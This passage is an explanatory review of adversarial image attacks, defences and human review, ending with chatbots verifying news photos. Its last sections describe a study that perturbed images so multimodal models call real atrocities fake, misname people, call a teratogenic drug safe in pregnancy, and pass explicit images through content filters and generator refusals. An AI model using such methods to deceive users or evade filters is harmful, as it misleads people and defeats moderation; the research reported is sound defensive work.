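Here *d* is the loss of clean accuracy and *R* is the robust accuracy. The undefended network is assumed to fail on every attacked picture. For the average CIFAR-10 model in the table, with *d* at 7.6 and *R* at 53.4, the defence breaks even when about one picture in eight is attacked. For the best model, compared with the best ordinary classifier, the figure is about one in fourteen. Few services face attacks on that scale. A defence can still be worthwhile if an error caused by an attacker does far more harm than an ordinary one, as it would at a border gate.

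Developers can partly choose the balance between accuracy on clean pictures and robustness to attack. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019, has one term in its loss for errors on clean pictures and another for answers that change under attack, and developers can adjust the weight between them. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100 it has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a best known robust accuracy of 41.80%. The most robust network has 75.22% and 42.66%, so MixedNUTS gains almost 8 points on clean pictures and loses less than one point under attack.

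Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy in ways that the average over clean test pictures does not show. In a demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, *RobustBench* lists an accuracy of 74.4% for an undefended network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training improves average accuracy over all the common kinds of damage to a picture, but a recognition system in a foggy place would do better without it.

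### Guaranteed limits

Better attacks can always lower a measured robust accuracy, but some defences come with a proof. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each one, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, more than half, gets this answer, no perturbation with a straight-line length below *R* can change it:

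$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

*σ* is the typical size of the noise in each colour value. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left.

If the noise is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale and 90% of the copies are classified as "cat", the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9), or about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof covers the worst case, in which all the noise patterns that produce another answer lie on the side towards which the attacker pushes. In that case, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the "cat" share from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. The argument uses only the shape of the noise, so it holds for any network and any attack, including those not yet invented.

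The guaranteed radius is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a length of 0.64 allows a change of about 3 steps out of 255 per colour value. On an ImageNet photograph, it allows less than half a step. Changing every value in such a photograph by the usual 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1. More noise widens the radius only if the network still recognises the picture, and noise of 0.5 shifts a typical colour value by about 128 steps. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a length of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet photographs.

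The software also has to estimate *p* from a sample. If it runs the network on 100,000 copies of one photograph and gets the same label every time, *p* is above 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the guaranteed radius to about 1.9 at this noise level.

Other proofs follow the range of possible values through the network layer by layer and require no noise. One network with this kind of proof on the RobustBench list has a proven accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%. The true figure must lie between the two. Without a proof, its accuracy could not be known this precisely. But the network gets only 44.73% of unaltered pictures right.

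### Cleaning the picture first

A developer can also try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the network, without retraining anything. Simple filters achieve little alone. Stalder and colleagues tested a bilateral filter, which blends neighbouring pixels of similar colour and keeps edges sharp. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0.2% accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack, and 1.0% when trained and run with the filter. Adding random noise before the filter raised this to 36.5%, but only to 18.9% when the attack averaged over the noise. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74.5% to 67.9%.

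Their combination does better when added to adversarial training, where it raised robust accuracy by 2 to 6 points even against the averaging attack. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter still hides part of the gradient, because the advantage at large budgets shrank when they used an attack designed for their filter.

An attacker who knows that images are being cleaned can usually plan for it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on images that AI agents read while carrying out tasks. When the attacker did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker did know it, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively.

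More elaborate defences use diffusion models, which learn to generate images by turning noise into pictures step by step. These defences add enough noise to the input to drown out the perturbation, then remove the noise and pass the result to the classifier. DiffPure's developers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for this early example, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

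That figure depends on how well the attack computes gradients through the purifier, which may run for hundreds of steps. *NADD* (2026) warns that the memory-saving method often used for this can overstate robust accuracy. BPDA does not help much either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that an attacker can ignore filters and compression when computing gradients because they barely change a clean picture, but a diffusion purifier redraws even clean pictures. The same study found that purifiers seldom restore the original picture and mostly just weaken the perturbation's effect.

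Tests of purifiers are therefore slow. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used a quick approximation of the gradient did not lower accuracy. An attack that computed the gradient through the whole purifier cut accuracy from 70.7% to about 20%, but handled only 16 pictures a day on a high-end chip. *NADD*, which proposes a purifier, reports results on only 512 pictures, and chance alone could move an accuracy figure from a sample of that size by about 4 points either way. This slowness hampers researchers more than attackers, because a researcher needs thousands of pictures for a reliable average. An attacker may need only one, which would take about an hour and a half at 16 a day.

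### When compression helps the attacker

Social media platforms compress almost every picture, and compression discards fine detail, including part of an adversarial perturbation. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found that compressing CIFAR-100 pictures after a single-step attack raised accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%.

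They also found that compression can help an attacker who alters the picture afterwards, such as someone with access to the platform's stored files. Compression removes detail that the network was using, so the compressed picture lies closer to the boundary with another label. In tests on 100 pictures, the share of small changes that left the answer correct fell as compression got stronger.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Evans and colleagues compare 23.4% accuracy under the ordinary single-step attack with 8.5% when compression came first, but their results at equal budgets are 10.0% and 8.5%. With projected gradient descent, one network kept 4.73% accuracy when compression came first and 0.01% without compression, so compression weakened the attack. The default settings for their ImageNet tests gave the attack on compressed pictures at least twice the budget of the ordinary attack.

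Six adversarially trained networks lost another 4.5 to 8.8 percentage points of accuracy when images were compressed before the attack. But in the ImageNet tests, strong JPEG compression alone reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3%. Evans and colleagues don't report the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on images that were compressed but not attacked, so compression alone may explain some or all of the extra loss.

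### Detecting altered pictures

A detector of altered inputs leaves the classifier as it is and tries to flag suspicious pictures for rejection or review. It is usually another neural network or a statistical test, and an attacker who knows about it can include it in the calculation:

$$\min_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L(\theta,\,x+r,\,l)+\lambda\,D(x+r)$$

*L* is the loss for the wrong label *l* that the attacker wants, *D* is the detector's suspicion score, and *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors and defeated all of them with loss functions of this kind.

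Detectors can still catch attackers who do not know about them, but false alarms limit their use. The winning detector in the face recognition contest found almost every altered picture but also flagged 3.5% of the unaltered ones. If a platform received a million pictures, 100 of them altered, the detector would flag about 35,000 unaltered pictures along with nearly all of the altered ones, so only about one alarm in 350 would be genuine. Liveness checks and proof of an image's origin avoid this particular problem because they do not look for traces of a perturbation.

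### Patches, faces and open-ended answers

Nearly all these figures are for changes of a few steps per colour value and a classifier with a fixed list of 10 to 1,000 labels. A patch makes much larger changes. A printed square of 50 by 50 pixels in an ImageNet photograph covers 7,500 colour values, and if it changes each by a typical 0.3, the perturbation has a straight-line length of about 26, compared with a guaranteed radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example. Adversarial training at 4/255 includes nothing like a patch, so a high ranking is little evidence that a model can withstand stickers on road signs or printed clothing.

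Face recognition has no fixed list of labels, so a defence has to keep different people's embeddings apart even if those people were not in the training data. In the face recognition contest, the adversarially trained entry had about ten times the error rate of the blurring entry on unaltered pictures. One entry does not prove that adversarial training cannot work for faces, but the CIFAR-10 figures are no evidence that it can.

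These tests are even harder to apply to chatbots that describe pictures. Robust accuracy requires one correct label for each picture, and randomised smoothing requires noisy copies to return the same answer, but a chatbot can describe the same photograph in many ways. A tester must first decide when two descriptions count as the same. The best purifier in the tests on AI agents kept 87.5% accuracy on 60 attacked inputs, but only against an attacker who did not know about it.

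## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

No defence stops every attack, and the software also makes ordinary errors, so the usual safeguard is to have a person check its answer before anyone acts on it. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, notes that police guidelines call this step "arguably the most important" part of a face search. The safeguard works only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer and is willing to overrule it.

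### Looking at an altered picture

Someone checking an object classifier can catch its error without noticing the perturbation. If the software labels a panda "gibbon", anyone who looks at both the picture and the label can see the mistake. This works because a small perturbation only slightly affects people's own judgement.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports that adversarial perturbations also influenced people's answers when they had only a short time to classify pictures. The team used perturbations that transferred strongly between models, and included an imitation of the eye's first processing steps when calculating them.

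Several of the same researchers continued this work in Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw a picture, for example of a dog, and chose between the true label and the attack's target label, such as "cat". As a control, the team added the same perturbation upside down, which removes nearly all its effect on a network. Error rates were roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbation. However, the perturbation budget was 32/255, which is large enough to hide useful detail. When people could look as long as they liked, they still got 13.5% of the cat and dog pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% for the control.

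Three larger experiments used perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When asked which looked more like a cat, people picked the version altered towards "cat" 52% of the time at 2/255, where guessing would give 50%. A network that the team had not used to compute the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time. People also made few errors when naming what a single altered picture showed, even at 16/255. The effect on people is real but much too weak to make a reviewer mistake one object for another.

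A reviewer could also save time by guessing which pictures the software is likely to get wrong. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested something close to this in eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images. They asked people to pick the machine's label from a short list, and people did so more often than chance would predict. The images included handwritten digits, natural photographs, 3D objects and patterns like television static.

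A later analysis, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputes this. It found that agreement with the machine was weak and varied widely between people and between images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, which work well when the list of possible labels is short. In five further experiments, agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled the choice of images and labels. Picking a label from a short list is also easier than a reviewer's task, because the reviewer doesn't know which pictures have fooled the software.

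Models that resist attacks do not sort pictures as people do either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for instance "lion" against "race car". Ten people chose between the two labels for each picture. Each model matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other people matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

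The first result shows only that none of the four stood out as closer to people. The two models always disagreed, so exactly one matched each person's choice, and the four figures had to average 50%. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust models that the team had not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these models, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement with people. The pictures went beyond the small changes that adversarial training covers. A reviewer who checks only the pictures that look difficult to a person will therefore miss some of the software's errors, even if the model is robust.

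### Comparing strangers' faces

A reviewer knows what a panda looks like but usually doesn't know the person in a photograph. People recognise familiar faces easily but are surprisingly bad at deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a photo comparison, and neither length of experience nor training explained why some officers were much better than others.

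These errors matter most when the software has wrongly reported a match. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* points out that a missed match often has a visible cause, such as a mask, an injury or a poor photograph. A false match usually happens because two people look alike, and the reviewer sees the same resemblance.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how often people catch false matches. They ran four commercial algorithms on about 9 million comparisons of high-quality photographs and picked the highest-scoring pairs of strangers at three levels of strictness. Then 801 untrained people each judged twelve pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person, without seeing the algorithm's verdict. Participants wrongly accepted 8.5% of the strangers' pairs from the loosest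 level (false match rates of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000) and 21% from the strictest (one in 100,000 to one in a million). They also rejected a third of the genuine matches.

A stricter threshold prevents far more errors than it adds, although Edakoth and colleagues warn that it weakens human oversight. At the strictest setting, the software lets through about a hundredth as many pairs of strangers as at the loosest. Reviewers accepted about two and a half times as large a share of those pairs, so roughly one-fortieth as many false matches would get past both the software and the reviewer. This figure is rough because the team tested the hardest pairs at each level.

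The share of false matches that reviewers accepted also varied nearly twofold among the four algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who compares only the algorithms' own error rates would not see this difference.

### Why a search is harder than a single comparison

In a one-to-one check, the software compares a traveller with one photograph. A search compares a suspect with everyone in a database and gives a reviewer the people who look most like the suspect. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is the wrong person, chosen for resembling the suspect. A larger database contains closer lookalikes.

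Suppose a reviewer separately judges the 12 strangers from the earlier example of a search of 12 million faces. If the reviewer wrongly accepts 21% of strangers as matches, they will accept two or three of the 12 on average. If the judgements are independent, the chance of rejecting all 12 is about 6%.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a realistic version of this task. Commercial software searched a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to each applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one face with an older photograph of the applicant. The reviewer had 18 seconds to pick the right face or say that the applicant wasn't there.

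| Reviewers | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have been right 50% of the time but would never have caught a fraud. The passport staff checked about 60 such lists a day at work, and years of service made no difference to their accuracy.

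Ageing explains some of the errors, since the two photographs of an adult applicant were nearly ten years apart on average. It can't explain the errors on lists that did not contain the applicant, which were also common. White and colleagues attribute these errors to the strangers' resemblance to the applicant. In an earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people made errors on only about 30% of trials. They chose from ten faces that researchers had selected by hand, using photographs taken minutes apart.

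Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. As an algorithm improves, it stops making the mistakes a person would spot at once, so the remaining false matches are closer lookalikes. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier work in which newer algorithms made the comparison harder for people.

### The pull of the software's answer

A reviewer usually sees the software's verdict as well as the faces. In Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, volunteers judged twelve pairs of faces. Some saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed the label came from a computer or from another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the "same" label and half saw the "different" label, regardless of which was correct. The analysis covered 343 people.

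To separate skill from willingness to say yes, the researchers used a measure called *d′*:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

*H* is the share of same-person pairs that reviewers accept, and *F* is the share of different-person pairs they accept. A reviewer who guesses at random has a *d′* of zero. A reviewer who becomes more willing to say "same" raises both *H* and *F*, which can leave *d′* unchanged.

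| Label shown | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

The differences in *d′* are within the margin of error. The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well in all three conditions, but a "same" label made them more willing to call two faces a match. Labels from a computer and from a person had the same effect, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. Telling reviewers to be sceptical of the software may therefore not be enough.

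Labels in real systems are mostly right, so following them is sensible, but catching the exceptions is difficult. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people a simulated system and told them truthfully that it was right 92.3% of the time. The volunteers saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, answered, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by copying the system every time.

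The system was wrong on six of the 78 pairs, and the volunteers did worse on those six after seeing its answer. Their accuracy fell by 31% from its starting level when they had 10 seconds to look, and by about 45% when they had 2 or 5 seconds. People who said they were guessing switched to the system's answer on 30% of pairs when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. The faces had disappeared by then, so they could not look again, as a real reviewer often could.

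Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, used the real output of a system that judged all 160 face pairs correctly, and told people that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. No participant was as accurate as the system. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more inclined to accept pairs as matches, and more overconfident on hard pairs, than people who saw the similarity score.

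Other information on the screen can mislead a reviewer too. In Stewart and Kukucka (2025), *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 volunteers compared a picture of a criminal suspect with three candidates, all presumably innocent lookalikes the researchers had found online. The volunteers could answer "none of them", but 74% picked somebody in one task and 57% in the other.

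In the first task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the candidate with 98 as looking most like the suspect, but they did not choose him more often. In the second, the researchers described one candidate, chosen at random, as having committed similar crimes. Of the people who picked anyone, 51% picked him and 26% picked the man who was supposedly in prison at the time of the crime. The two tasks can't be compared directly, because the first used only white faces and the second only Black ones. Most volunteers also did badly on a memory check, so some may have paid little attention.

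### Training and procedure

The seven examiners in the passport study scored about 21 points higher than their colleagues, mainly because they picked the wrong face less often. They missed the applicant's real photograph as often as their colleagues did. The study can't show whether training made them better or whether people with a talent for faces had stayed in the job. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) found that scores on a test of face memory did not predict accuracy on the study's own task, and advises against selecting staff on one test. White and colleagues suggest testing staff on simulated versions of their actual work.

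Many people who use these systems have had no relevant training. Stewart and Kukucka cite the US Government Accountability Office, which reported in 2023 that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

A change of procedure may help more than a short course. A reviewer's opinion is a useful check only to the extent that it is independent of the software's. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes an earlier study that combined separate judgements by people and algorithms, with nearly perfect results. Stewart and Kukucka recommend shuffling the candidates, leaving out their criminal records, and hiding the scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The first judgement is then independent, and the reviewer can still use the score afterwards. The results of Mueller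 and colleagues suggest that seeing the score is better than seeing only a verdict. A second reviewer should not know what the first one decided. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died, because a reviewer who chooses one of them is unreliable.

### From the laboratory to the job

These experiments show how well people compare faces and in which direction a label biases them. They are a poor guide to the error rate of a particular police force or passport office, and some differences between the laboratory and real work suggest that real work is harder. In the laboratory, half the pairs or lists often contain what the reviewer is looking for. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so an officer who checks 60 lists a day would meet a fraud about once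 in seven working days. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In an experiment that Mueller and colleagues describe, volunteers missed about a quarter of the mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half of them when only a tenth of the pairs were.

Surveillance camera images are also much worse than the passport-style pictures in most of these tests. *Peepers & Pixels* found no earlier study that clearly defined the resolution below which people's judgements become unreliable.

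Other differences could make real reviewers more accurate. An investigator may have hours instead of seconds, and can check an alibi, a tattoo or a phone record. But these checks help only if someone makes them before acting on the match, as some wrongful arrests have shown. Georgetown Law's *A Forensic Without the Science* also warns that the software and the person may each compound the other's mistakes. None of these face-matching experiments tested moderators or news editors, who judge many kinds of pictures besides faces, often quickly and with a caption beside them.

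The face-matching experiments also had no attacker, and a reviewer's chance of catching one depends on the kind of attack. If someone adds a small perturbation to their own photograph so that the system matches it to a victim, the photograph still looks like the attacker, and a reviewer who compares the two faces has a fair chance of noticing. The comparison is much harder if the attacker picks a victim who looks similar or submits a morph of both faces.

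Evasion is a different problem because the reviewer never gets the case, as when a person's altered face drops off the candidate list or a filter passes a violent picture as harmless. To find such misses, an organisation has to check a random sample of what the software did not flag. White and colleagues propose a similar test for the reviewers, in which managers insert known matches into the daily lists and count how many the staff find.

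## Trusting automated recognition in news and on social media

A passport office can employ reviewers and test how well they do, but someone who sees a shocking picture on social media has to judge it alone and often turns to software for help. They may ask a chatbot whether the picture is real or who is in it, run a reverse image search to find earlier copies, or upload it to a detector of AI-generated images. By then, the platform has often run the picture through a model that finds violent or sexual content for removal.

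### How many people ask a chatbot

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). Only 1% called a chatbot their main source of news. A third of those who used chatbots for news, or about 3% of all respondents, asked them to judge how reliable a source was. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of US adults use chatbots for news.

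In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of people who used chatbots for news trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else. Fewer than half of these chatbot users said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

On the social network X, people check posts in public by tagging Grok, the site's built-in chatbot. *@Grok Is This True?* counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The count covers written claims as well as pictures.

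In *Fact-check?* (2026), three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers disagreed on about two posts in five, agreement with them is a poor measure of accuracy. Many posts get no other check. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that few carried a visible correction from Community Notes, X's system of volunteer-written notes.

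### Wrong answers about unaltered pictures

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten news photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real and where it came from. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of 280 answers had the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, got all three right just over a quarter of the time. Every chatbot labelled at least one of the genuine photographs as AI-made, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high mislabelled six.

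Most of these errors came from the way the chatbots searched. Most of the chatbots wrote a description of the picture and searched for those words, whereas a reverse image search turns the picture into a compact fingerprint of its colours, shapes and textures and looks for a match in a database. One chatbot matched a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco to a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. Grok mistook a flood in Valencia, Spain, for one in Venice because somebody in the photograph wore a "Venice Beach" T-shirt.

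The verdict could also differ between a downloaded copy of a photograph and a screenshot of it. Microsoft's Copilot responded to a screenshot of one picture with a report that listed camera data and searches in three image databases. The screenshot contained no camera data, and the report gave the wrong place, date and photographer.

Models have improved since then, but similar errors continued in 2026. On 28 February, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. An aerial photograph of more than a hundred graves dug for the victims became one of the best-known pictures of the war. Sky TG24's *Strage di bambine in Iran, l'AI non riconosce la foto delle tombe* (2026) describes a test by the *Guardian* in which Google's Gemini attributed the photograph to the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Grok attributed it to a Covid burial ground in Jakarta. When the journalists objected, Gemini changed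 its answer to Gaza, then to Tehran during the pandemic, and then to an earthquake in southern Iran. The sources the chatbots cited either did not exist or did not contain the picture.

Researchers confirmed the location from satellite images, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*. The Indian fact-checker BOOM reported that Grok also gave three different origins for a single video that people linked to the strike, two of them within 24 hours. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that AI gives every side in a war a way to cast lasting doubt on documented events. A confident wrong answer about a real photograph adds to that doubt even if nobody planned it.

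Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, started testing chatbots systematically in February 2026. Just before publishing each article, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. In five months they found 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model described an AI-made picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Another Gemini model wrongly identified real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-made.

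Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so its count of errors does not give an error rate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. Both objections are relevant to how often ordinary users see such errors, but they cast less doubt on whether the errors happen, since other journalists found them on the public versions.

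Wrong verdicts can also change what people believe. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which AI fact-checks lowered belief in true headlines that the AI had wrongly labelled false, and raised belief in false headlines for which it gave an uncertain answer. Fact-checks by people made readers better at telling true headlines from false ones. The experiment suggests that even an uncertain answer from an automated system can mislead, though pictures may work differently.

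### Detectors of AI-made images

A detector of AI-made images is a classifier trained on real and generated pictures. It gives a more specific result than a chatbot does, and professional fact-checkers use such tools. In December 2026, two detectors rated a photograph of Donald Trump walking with John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999, as at least 99% likely to contain AI-made content. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) also includes stronger evidence, the original photograph published in June 2025, which shows only Trump.

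Chatbots are a poor substitute for these tools. In a report by the news agency AFP, carried by RNZ (2025), both Gemini and Copilot identified a protest picture as genuine, although somebody had made it with Gemini.

Some generators make detection easier by adding a watermark, an invisible pattern in the finished picture. Full Fact used one, called SynthID, to show that a viral picture of an Iranian footballer with a pink school bag came from OpenAI's tools. A watermark is much firmer evidence than a classifier's score, because the generator adds it deliberately. A picture without a watermark may still be AI-generated, since many generators don't add one.

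An attacker can try to make a detector classify a generated picture as real or a real one as generated. Malekzadeh Goradel's group trained classifiers to tell AI image generators apart, and these became much easier to fool at high resolution. But they were research models, and the result doesn't show how often attacks would succeed against the tools that fact-checkers use.

A detector also can't identify a false caption on a genuine photograph. If someone claimed that a real photograph of the Minab graves was taken in Jakarta, even a perfect detector would classify the photograph as real.

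### Making a chatbot vouch for a falsehood

Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2026 that an attacker can deliberately make a chatbot give false verdicts about pictures, a technique they call AI authority laundering. The attacker alters a picture slightly so that the chatbot responds as if it showed something else, while the picture looks unchanged to the user. Training the chatbot to be more honest or more careful does not help, because it already follows its rules and answers honestly about what it perceives.

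The researchers planned each attack by imagining a perfect one, in which the attacker shows the user one picture and gives the chatbot another. Even then, if a user asks a chatbot with access to the news whether Elon Musk died today, no picture will make it answer yes, because the news does not support it. But suppose the user sees a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, the chatbot receives a photograph of Musk, and the question is "who is it?" The chatbot will answer "Elon Musk", and anyone who reads the exchange will take the headline to be about him. On X, the attacker can post both the picture and the question.

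To see how closely real perturbations approach this, the team altered photographs of eight well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the selection of prisoners at Auschwitz-Birkenau. They moved each picture's embedding towards the embedding of the words "fake news", with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then asked each of six models five times whether each event was real. The table shows the share of each model's 40 answers that judged the event to be fake. It also shows each model's results in the test where the team altered photographs of ten public figures to pass for one another. Claude and GPT have no identity figures because they refused to name people in this test.

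| Model | Real event judged fake | Gave the attacker's chosen name | Did not give the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

For seven of the eight photographs, every model judged the event fake at least once. But eight photographs are a small sample, and five answers about the same picture are not independent. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how often the models made this judgment about the unaltered photographs. Part of Claude's 37.5%, for example, could be ordinary error, since the Tow Center's chatbots called some genuine news pictures AI-made without any attack, though such errors are less likely for pictures as famous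 as these.

The models may sometimes have reacted to visible traces of tampering instead of to the "fake news" embedding. In the published moon landing example, ChatGPT answered that the image "appears altered", which is true of the file, although the question was about the event. Testing a control image with an equally large perturbation aimed at something neutral would show which caused the answer. The result is equally misleading for the user in either case.

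False answers can also endanger people. The team altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to make the models see a prenatal supplement. Five models called it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and warned against it. Like the other medicine-box attacks, this one needed a budget of 32/255. In a test of shopping advice, all the models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, but all switched after the team altered the picture of the cheaper watch to match a Rolex.

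### Image search and content filters

A careful user might check the chatbot's answer with a reverse image search, but Zhang and colleagues found that the same perturbation can mislead that too. Google's search correctly identified an unaltered photograph of Donald Trump but returned results about Elon Musk for the altered version. For an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy, Google, Yandex and Bing returned only generic results. A screenshot of an altered picture could also mislead a search.

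Giving a chatbot access to image search is unlikely to correct its mistake, because both tools can fail on the same picture. However, these are single examples, and the study gives no success rate for searches. A user can still search for the caption's text or look for news reports of the event, since neither method depends on the pixels.

An attacker targeting a content filter wants people to see what a picture shows and the software to miss it. Researchers altered explicit pictures that two commercial filters had flagged with high confidence. Neither filter flagged the altered versions. Three image generators that had refused to edit the originals accepted most of the altered ones, and their output was still explicit. A similar method got around one generator's ban on editing pictures of public figures.

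The researchers suggest that the part of the system that accepts or rejects a request depends on the embedding, while the part that draws the new picture copies what is visible. This would explain why the filter responds to a harmless picture and the generator reproduces the forbidden one. They infer this from the output, since the companies don't publish how their systems work. O-Attack's success against chatbots used as moderators points to the same weakness.

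### What limits these attacks

Zhang and colleagues chose the pictures and targets by hand for all the demonstrations, and not every combination works. In the identity test, attacks worked better between people of the same gender. Attempts to make a photograph of a man pass for a chosen woman succeeded only 23% of the time. Because the test used ten public figures, chance differences in pose or lighting could account for part of the difference.

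The perturbations can also leave faint patterns in high-resolution pictures at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, which an attentive user might notice. A smaller budget hides the patterns better, but in the identity test the chosen name almost never appeared at 4/255. Some easier attacks did succeed at 4/255, such as one that made most models stop recommending an Apple Watch.

Claude Opus 4.6 described an AI-made portrait of a woman and its altered copy as two people of different genders. But when asked which picture somebody had manipulated, it and the other models in the test correctly chose the altered one because of its visible noise. Users often view pictures on a phone, where such noise is harder to see, and they don't usually have the original for comparison.

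A model's refusal to name people gives only partial protection. The team altered a screenshot of an article about an arrest for drug dealing so that its embedding matched that of a picture of Musk, who had nothing to do with the case. GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to identify anyone. When the team did the same with an article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models named Musk in every attempt, although the text gave the actor's name. The researchers think the refusals depended on the article's subject.

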